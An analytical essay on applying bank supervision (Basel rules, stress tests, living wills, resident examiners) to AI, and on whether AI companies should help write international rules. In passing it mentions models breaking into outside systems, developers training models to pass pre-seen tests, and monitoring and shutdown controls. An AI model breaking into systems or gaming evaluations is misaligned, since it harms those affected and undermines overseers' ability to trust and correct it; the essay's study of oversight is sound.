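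The clearest evidence against the claim is that the United States, the EU and their allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half the total, after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. These governments put punishing Russia ahead of keeping central bank reserves out of politics. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, suspended Russia within weeks. Yet GZERO Media later listed the bank among the places where rivals work together despite their conflicts.

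But some of the technical work carried on. The Basel Committee's published sample of large banks included Sberbank, a Russian state-owned bank under Western sanctions, every year up to the end of 2024. China's five biggest banks accept the same formula as JPMorgan. Rivals seem able to agree on how to measure a danger and to keep measuring it during a serious dispute, but emergency help seems to go to allies. For AI, this suggests that the scientific panel and shared testing methods are more likely to work than a stability board that would have to act during a US–China crisis.

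### How well the regulators have done

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors around the world rushed to sell assets for cash. They sold even US government bonds, normally among the safest assets, and the market for them nearly stopped working. Banks had much more capital than in 2008, and most kept lending. The worst trouble came from hedge funds, money-market funds and other firms outside the strictest rules. The Federal Reserve ended the panic by buying more than $1 trillion of government bonds in about a month and by offering dollars to the same 14 central banks as before.

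Bank regulators made the banks safer while risk built up elsewhere. An AI regime that supervised only the biggest developers could likewise shift dangerous work to smaller companies or to people who modify open-weight models.

The countercyclical buffer was tested in March 2020, with mixed results. Britain had built one up and cut it to zero so that banks could lend more. The United States had never switched its buffer on, so it had nothing to release. Supervisors find it hard to tell a booming industry to slow down, and an AI regulator would find it just as hard to declare a "surge" while companies and voters were enjoying it.

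When Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, it was on the list of systemically important banks and had extra capital, a failure plan and close supervision. At the end of 2022 its main capital ratio was 14.1 percent, comfortably above its requirement. But after years of scandals and losses, its customers had withdrawn about 110 billion Swiss francs in three months. Capital doesn't stop a run by customers who no longer trust the bank's managers. The Swiss central bank lent it more than 150 billion francs, the government arranged its sale to UBS, and the crisis didn't spread much further. The rescue left Switzerland with one bank that was even harder to replace, and UBS moved to a higher category on the next list.

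Silicon Valley Bank had failed nine days earlier. It was far too small for the list, whose formula is based on size, yet the US government judged the danger to other banks serious enough to protect every depositor. A formula based on the number of users could similarly miss a small AI laboratory with a dangerous model.

Overall, this is a respectable record. The world has had no repeat of 2008, although nobody can say how much of that is due to the rules and how much to the rescues. In each case, though, a central bank's money ended the emergency. Technoprudentialism would have to copy the preventive rules and do without central bank rescues, which worked fastest.

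Prevention also tends to weaken as a crisis recedes. American regulators proposed stricter capital rules in 2023, met a backlash and published a new version in March 2026. They expected the new version, together with changes to stress tests, to lower requirements modestly, according to the law firm Debevoise (2026). EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that at the start of December the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize the capital rules and the revised surcharge for the largest banks. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) described JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America opposing a change to one term of the surcharge formula that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported. AI developers would fight at least as hard over the definition of "autonomy".

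### Which functions can pass from banks to AI

Mehta answers these objections by saying, "I transfer Basel's function, not its form". A capital ratio, for example, is a form, and its function is what it does for the public. Mehta concedes that ratios and tiers could look rigorous without being so, and give false assurance. The reply is fair, but it has to be tested separately for each function.

Comparing companies with one another is the part of bank supervision that transfers most easily to AI. Bank supervisors often put the same question to several banks at once, which shows them which banks are out of line and what all of them have missed. The nonprofit evaluator METR has already done something similar with AI companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including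 the models' unedited reasoning. All four took part voluntarily, so a company with something to hide could have declined. Supervisors would need a law to make participation compulsory.

The bank practice of having resident examiners carries over to AI firms in a weaker form. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, citing the supervisors who work inside banks. The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR was understaffed, that its staff had too many friends at AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave them. Anthropic went ahead with the arrangement a month later. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets conditions for independence, such as holding no shares in the company. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent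 chez Anthropic*, reported that the six METR evaluators could publish their conclusions without the company's approval.

Their first big test came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Bank examiners' reports are mostly confidential too, but they go in full to an authority that can give the bank orders, while METR can only publish what remains. Sending the full version to a regulator with legal powers, such as the EU's AI Office, would fix much of this problem.

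Common standards are the part of bank supervision that current US practice has copied least. The six companies that signed a White House accord in September have promised to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. If each company writes its own standards, auditors could approve different levels of safety at different companies.

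Bank regulators have faced a similar problem. Large banks may estimate their own risk-weighted assets, and some chose assumptions that lowered the total. The latest Basel rules therefore set a floor at 72.5 percent of what a standard formula gives. If a bank's own model gives $300 billion and the standard formula gives $500 billion, the bank must use $362.5 billion. Mehta would have AI companies publish both their own figure for Compute-at-Risk and one from a standard table, so that outsiders could see the gap. This would work as soon as experts agreed on the table, even if the figures were imprecise.

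Bank stress tests could be adapted for AI firms. The Federal Reserve tests whether a bank could survive a hypothetical recession. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reported that the Fed voted 6–1 in September to invite comment on its scenarios and models every year and to average the results over two years. Both changes make requirements easier for banks to predict, but they would be mistakes for AI. A developer that saw the test beforehand could train its model to pass, and a two-year average would mix today's model with a far less capable one. Unannounced exercises would suit AI better. For example, the supervisor could simulate a theft and time how long the company takes to notice. Mehta plans to use drills of this kind to test the early-warning system itself.

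In AI supervision, capital buffers no longer serve their main purpose of absorbing losses, but they can still slow a company's expansion. For example, a rule that bars an under-tested model from gaining new users or tools gives the company a reason to test it. The lender of last resort doesn't carry over to AI, and market discipline doesn't either, for now.

Banks also write plans for their own failure, known as living wills. An AI company's version would cover how it would shut down a dangerous model, who could give the order, and which customers would lose a service they depend on. Like a kill switch, the plan would help only with models that run on computers the company controls. The authorities might also set it aside in a crisis, as they did with Credit Suisse's. A supervisor should therefore test the plan as well as read it. It could have the company switch off a widely used model for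 an hour, at a time agreed with hospitals and other critical customers, to see what stops working.

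## Giving companies a seat

Bremmer and Suleyman want AI companies to help write the rules as well as obey them. This goes further than anything in the financial model, where regulators consult banks and then decide for themselves. In their December 2023 essay, Bremmer and Suleyman accepted that bringing companies into high-level diplomacy might have no precedent.

### What companies would and would not get

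In *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman propose admitting technology companies to international summits, involving them in drafting any agreement on AI from the start, and having them sign it. The finished rules would bind the companies, but they would not have the rights and privileges of states, because states act on behalf of their citizens. Governments alone would handle some matters, which the article doesn't specify. States would keep a final veto and would have to guard against regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to serve the interests of the industry it regulates. Groups such as scientists and trade unions would also take part, but the article doesn't mention them signing agreements.

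It is unclear whether companies would vote. In his video summary of *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer said only that they would not get "equal votes", and he described the stability board as a group of both national and technology actors. The article itself describes a technocratic body that deals directly with companies. Under Bremmer's description, a company might help decide whether to take down its own model.

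The veto also protects the public less than it seems to. A government can use it to block a rule that favours companies too much, but not to add a strict rule that companies have kept out of the draft.

### What international law allows

A company could play anything from a minor part, commenting on drafts, to a major one, answering to a tribunal for breaking the rules.

| Role | What the company could do | What international law allows | Example |
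|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted | Give evidence and comment on drafts | Any body may do this | Banks comment on FSB proposals |
| Observer | Attend and speak | The members decide; the UN General Assembly admits few bodies other than states and intergovernmental organizations | The International Chamber of Commerce, since 2016 |
| Voting member | Vote on rules or budgets | Possible if the founding document provides for it | Employers in the ILO; vaccine makers on the board of the vaccine alliance Gavi |
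| Signatory | Sign alongside governments | A declaration or a contract, but not a treaty | The White House accord of September 2026 |
| Party with enforceable duties | Answer to a tribunal for breaches | Usually through a contract or national law, rarely under a treaty | Companies exploring the deep seabed |

The idea that companies should sign "any agreements" is hard to fit with the law of treaties, which is made for states and international organizations. In 1952 the International Court of Justice ruled that an oil concession between Iran and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was only a contract, although the League of Nations had helped to settle the dispute that led to it. A company can sign a declaration instead. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Several missed the deadline and were not penalized.

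A contract can be much stricter. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, over 200 clothing brands signed a legally binding safety agreement with trade unions. Independent engineers inspected the factories. The unions took two brands to arbitration, and one settled for $2.3 million. AI companies could sign a similar contract with a stability board, agreeing to follow its removal orders and to let an arbitrator fine them.

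The law of the sea goes further still. A company that wants to mine the international seabed needs a state to sponsor it and a contract with the International Seabed Authority, and a special chamber can judge disputes between the company and the Authority. Companies accept this because the Authority controls access to the minerals they want. Even so, in 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for permission to mine from the United States instead, which never joined the treaty. An AI body would have less to offer than the Authority, unless governments allowed only companies that signed up to buy chips or enter their markets.

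Governments may resist even the weaker roles. Chesterman (2025) observes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that bodies like the UN are often ill-suited to direct participation by companies and vehemently opposed to it. In its first resolution on regulating AI, in March 2024, the General Assembly only encouraged the private sector to obey applicable laws.

### Precedents for sharing the table

The International Labour Organization (ILO) comes closest to giving business a real vote. Its employer delegates represent national employers' associations rather than single companies, and they can vote against their own government. Each state then decides whether to ratify the resulting convention, so it keeps the veto that Bremmer and Suleyman want.

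Giving industry a quarter of the votes, as the ILO does with employers, roughly halves the number of governments it has to win over to block a convention. The ILO has 187 member states, so a full conference has 748 votes, of which governments hold 374 and employers and workers hold 187 each. A convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast, so 250 opponents can block it if everyone votes. If all the employers vote against it, they need the governments of only 32 countries to join them. If only governments voted, blocking it would take 63 countries.

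In 2012 employers used their position at the ILO to dispute whether one of its conventions protects the right to strike, and the conference committee that examines the worst violations of labour standards could not agree on which cases to discuss. The dispute went on for more than a decade and reached the International Court of Justice.

The ILO balances employers with workers, who have their own organizations and know what they want from the talks. No group has an obvious claim to the workers' role in AI governance. In what Chesterman calls the tragedy of AI governance, the users who have an interest in restraining companies lack the leverage to do it, and the companies have no interest in using their own leverage to restrain themselves if that reduces their profits. Trade unions could represent people who might lose their jobs to AI, but they could hardly represent everyone who might die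 in a pandemic.

Bremmer and Suleyman cite the Partnership on AI as a good mixed forum. It is a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, research institutions, charities and civil society groups. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016. The article doesn't mention that Suleyman was one of its first two chairs. The Partnership publishes useful guidance on subjects such as synthetic media, but it can't bind its members. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, saying it had seen no sign that the Partnership had changed member companies' attitudes. Baidu, the first Chinese company to join the Partnership, left the same year. This makes the Partnership a reasonable model for discussion but a poor one for making or enforcing rules.

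Bremmer and Suleyman's proposal to give companies a seat differs from their model, the FSB, which gives banks none. The FSB is supposed to consult the private sector under its charter, and banks send in comments, often through an association, the Institute of International Finance.

### Whether technology companies rival states

Few critics have replied to the article in print. Most objections to its treatment of companies come from older arguments about the technopolar order or from writing about Big Tech in general.

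In *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order*, Bremmer (2021) described large technology companies as geopolitical actors. The best-known reply came a few weeks later from Stephen Walt, an international relations scholar at Harvard. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) reprints part of his column. Walt argued that companies owe privileges such as limited liability to governments, and that only governments can legitimately use force. The Chinese company Huawei suddenly could not get chips because a government had blocked the sales. Walt added that in an emergency people turn to the government, not to Apple's chief executive.

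A more mocking commentary in Tufts University's *Faculty & Staff Media* pointed out that a *Washington Post* columnist had credited "experts" with the term "technopolarity" but linked to Bremmer. Bremmer conceded some of Walt's case in GZERO Media's *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, where he called corporations "state creations" and said their takeover of state functions was partly a policy choice.

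Later events support both men. GZERO Media recounts how Elon Musk's company SpaceX kept Ukraine online after the Russian invasion of 2022. Musk later refused to extend the service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, and even the Pentagon couldn't change his mind. But Chesterman notes that China has since broken the internet company Alibaba into six parts. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes a dispute in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of Anthropic's models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it, while American forces were using its Claude model in operations against Iran.

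That dispute suggests that Walt is right that governments can coerce companies, but also that governments depend on them. Bradford (2026), in *How technology is reshaping the world order*, describes technology firms as both "new governors" and central assets for governments. Weymouth, in *Digital Disintegration*, presents export controls and bans on foreign platforms as states' response to the power that private firms have over AI.

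If companies were truly sovereign, governments would need their consent and might reasonably offer them a vote in exchange. But if governments can coerce companies and know too little about their models, they mainly need information, which they can get by making the companies testify.

### Capture and the lesson of Basel II

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule may be worth billions to a few companies and only a few dollars to each member of the public, so the companies have far more reason to lobby.

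Basel II, the set of international bank rules published in 2004, is a good test because the regulators gave the banks no vote. The Institute of International Finance wanted large banks to calculate their own risks with internal models, and the Basel Committee largely agreed. When American regulators tried out the rules in 2005, they found that required capital would fall by about 15.5 percent in total, and by about 26 percent at the median bank. Alarmed, they delayed the rules and added temporary floors on required capital.

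The political scientist Ranjit Lall concluded in a 2012 article, *From Failure to Failure*, that the largest international banks had captured the process. They got involved before smaller banks and other groups knew what was at stake, and those groups later found the main decisions hard to reverse. Kevin Young partly disagreed in the same journal that year, finding that banks had excellent access to the Basel Committee but that regulators often refused their requests. Attendance lists are therefore weak evidence of capture, and changes to the text are better evidence.

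Both accounts should worry anyone who wants companies involved "from the outset". Lall's account suggests that the earliest participants gain the most. The case for internal models also resembled the case for seating AI companies, since it held that banks understood their own risks better than regulators did. They probably did, but this gave them an opportunity to underestimate those risks.

Denying companies a seat wouldn't prevent capture either, because a company that can build its next data centre elsewhere can influence ministers without a vote. The Irish Examiner opinion article *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI* argues that governments avoid imposing rules on AI companies because they want the companies' investment. At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, the press paid more attention to the investments France had secured than to public-interest projects.

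### Mandate, size and Suleyman's own interest

Bremmer and Suleyman concede that companies may lack the legitimacy that comes from a social contract, democracy or the provision of public goods. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, in War on the Rocks, makes the related argument that Big Tech companies in general take the privileges of state-like power without accepting its responsibilities. Voters can't remove a chief executive who agrees to a bad AI treaty the way they can remove a minister.

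A company's founding mission isn't a reliable substitute for a public mandate. Chesterman cites OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit meant to benefit humanity without having to make money. In November 2023 its nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days he was back, and new directors replaced most of the board.

A seat could also entrench the largest companies, since organizers are most likely to invite them. Segal warns that companies might set technical and safety standards that later constrain governments. Standards based on the leaders' current practice would burden smaller rivals much more than the leaders. Bremmer and Suleyman reply that recognizing some companies as systemically important doesn't mean stifling start-ups, and that better enforcement would help everyone. That may be true of an emergency hotline, but it is harder to believe of a committee that drafts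 standards, since its members compete with the companies outside it.

Suleyman has an interest in this argument, as head of Inflection AI in 2023 and of Microsoft AI now. That is a reason to look for support from people who have nothing to gain, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### The reply that rules without companies will fail

Bremmer and Suleyman answer these objections by arguing that governments neither understand nor control AI, so any structure that leaves out "the real agents of AI power is doomed to fail". With earlier technologies, they add, governments gave companies so much freedom that the companies overstepped, and governments then reacted harshly, which served neither the companies nor the public. They argue that if governments and companies worked together from the start, costly, adversarial regulation would be less necessary.

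Companies' knowledge of AI is a strong reason to give them a seat. Segal reports that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Regulators who draft rules without speaking to developers will make mistakes, such as requiring a test that no longer measures anything.

But consultation would be enough to avoid most of those mistakes. The EU took comments from companies while independent experts wrote its code of practice. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025 but must still obey the law behind it. A government can bind companies without their signatures when it controls access to a market they want. Consent matters more for tasks that depend on speed or goodwill, such as reporting a theft within hours or helping to trace copies of a stolen model. It also matters in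 countries without an AI law.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord resembled what Bremmer and Suleyman had proposed in that a government and the leading American developers signed the same document, but only one government took part.

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites an unnamed source as saying that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about the accord at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he pitched the idea at the dinner, which was for Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text. Amazon and Suleyman's employer, Microsoft, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign the accord, which is the closest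 thing yet to Suleyman's own proposal.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
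- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. According to the accord's text, it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. Basu described the accord as formalizing industry self-regulation (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

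The charter that the government's AI task force adopted in October gave it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force had commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. On December 3 the task force and the companies added dates to the accord. Stan reports that each company is to meet the deadlines for auditors and minimum standards, and also to form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. The wording for the last layer is softer. In the White House statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January.

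The accord partly supports the argument for including companies. They agreed in days on something governments would have taken years to negotiate, and the text addresses a problem they had just experienced, models breaking into outside systems. But it has almost none of the protections that Bremmer and Suleyman wanted. It creates no legal duty, and unions, scientists and civil society groups didn't sign it. The head of a regulated company reportedly wrote the first draft. OpenAI's experience in 2023 is also a reason to doubt the board committees, because the executives they will oversee may have more support among investors and staff than the directors do.

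### Anthropic's draft bill

Companies can also draft legislation without holding an official seat. In October 2026, *Politico* published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

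That would put the burden of proof on the government, the reverse of what Bremmer and Suleyman proposed. Anthropic had some reason to want a court involved, since the Pentagon had punished it months earlier. But a court can review an order promptly without making the government prove an imminent catastrophe. Amodei is the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, so the bill suggests that even a company worried about AI will draft rules that suit developers.

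The bill would also have overridden some state laws. After the leak, Anthropic said the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Publication led within days to a change that private lobbying might never have produced, which is a good argument for publishing every draft a company gives to lawmakers.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A government could send people into the companies instead of bringing companies into the regulator. Six METR evaluators already work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in mid-November 2026, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

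These arrangements provide the knowledge that Bremmer and Suleyman say governments lack, without giving the company a vote on any rule. Their weakness is that the company chooses the evaluators, agrees on the scope and decides what is confidential, as Anthropic did with METR's November assessment.

Working inside a company can also make evaluators less independent. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why it had missed the problems that led to the financial crisis. Staff told Beim that examiners stationed at the big banks had become too deferential, and one said that this capture was visible within weeks. Those examiners had legal powers and government salaries. METR's evaluators have neither, although they are free to publish, which bank examiners are not. Rotating evaluators between companies every year or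 two would help, as would letting a public body choose them.

### Safeguards, and how capture would show

Bremmer and Suleyman warn about capture but don't explain how to prevent it. The simplest safeguard is recusal, where a company's representatives leave the room when a body discusses that company's model, an incident involving it or a penalty against it. Recusal works for individual cases but not for general rules, because a rule such as a threshold for safety testing affects every developer present, and all of them would have to leave. For general rules, it is safer to let companies give evidence but have only governments vote.

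To make lobbying visible, the body would list who met whom and on what subject, publish each company's proposed wording, and explain which changes it accepted. Emergency meetings could stay secret for a few months. Outsiders could then study lobbying over AI rules as Young did for banking. Suppose companies ask for 40 changes to a draft and get 30, while civil society groups ask for 40 and get 4. The gap alone doesn't prove capture, because the companies may have been correcting technical errors. If 25 of their 30 changes weakened a duty, capture would be a much better explanation.

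A regulator also needs technical staff who can check what companies tell it. Fees on the largest developers could pay for them, as fees on banks pay for the European Central Bank's supervisors, provided the companies can't withhold the money after an unwelcome decision. Without such staff, a regulator has to rely on the companies' test results. An observer could detect this by counting how many of the figures in a safety decision came from the developer alone.

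Limits on moving between regulator and company are harder to get right. American law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank within a year of examining it. An AI regulator could copy this rule and make its most senior officials wait longer. But AI companies pay so well that a long ban on everyone might deter the engineers the regulator most needs, so the regulator would have to pay people during the waiting period. It would be a warning sign if officials left for a company soon after ruling in its favour, especially if nobody moved to its smaller rivals or to public-interest groups.

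Capture would also show in the pattern of the body's decisions. Deadlines would slip without consequences, exceptions would suit the companies with seats, and new duties would fall mostly on their competitors. The accord offers an early chance to check for capture. If all six companies hire auditors and nobody outside the companies has learned of any serious failing a year later, either the controls are unusually good or the auditors are accountable to the wrong people.
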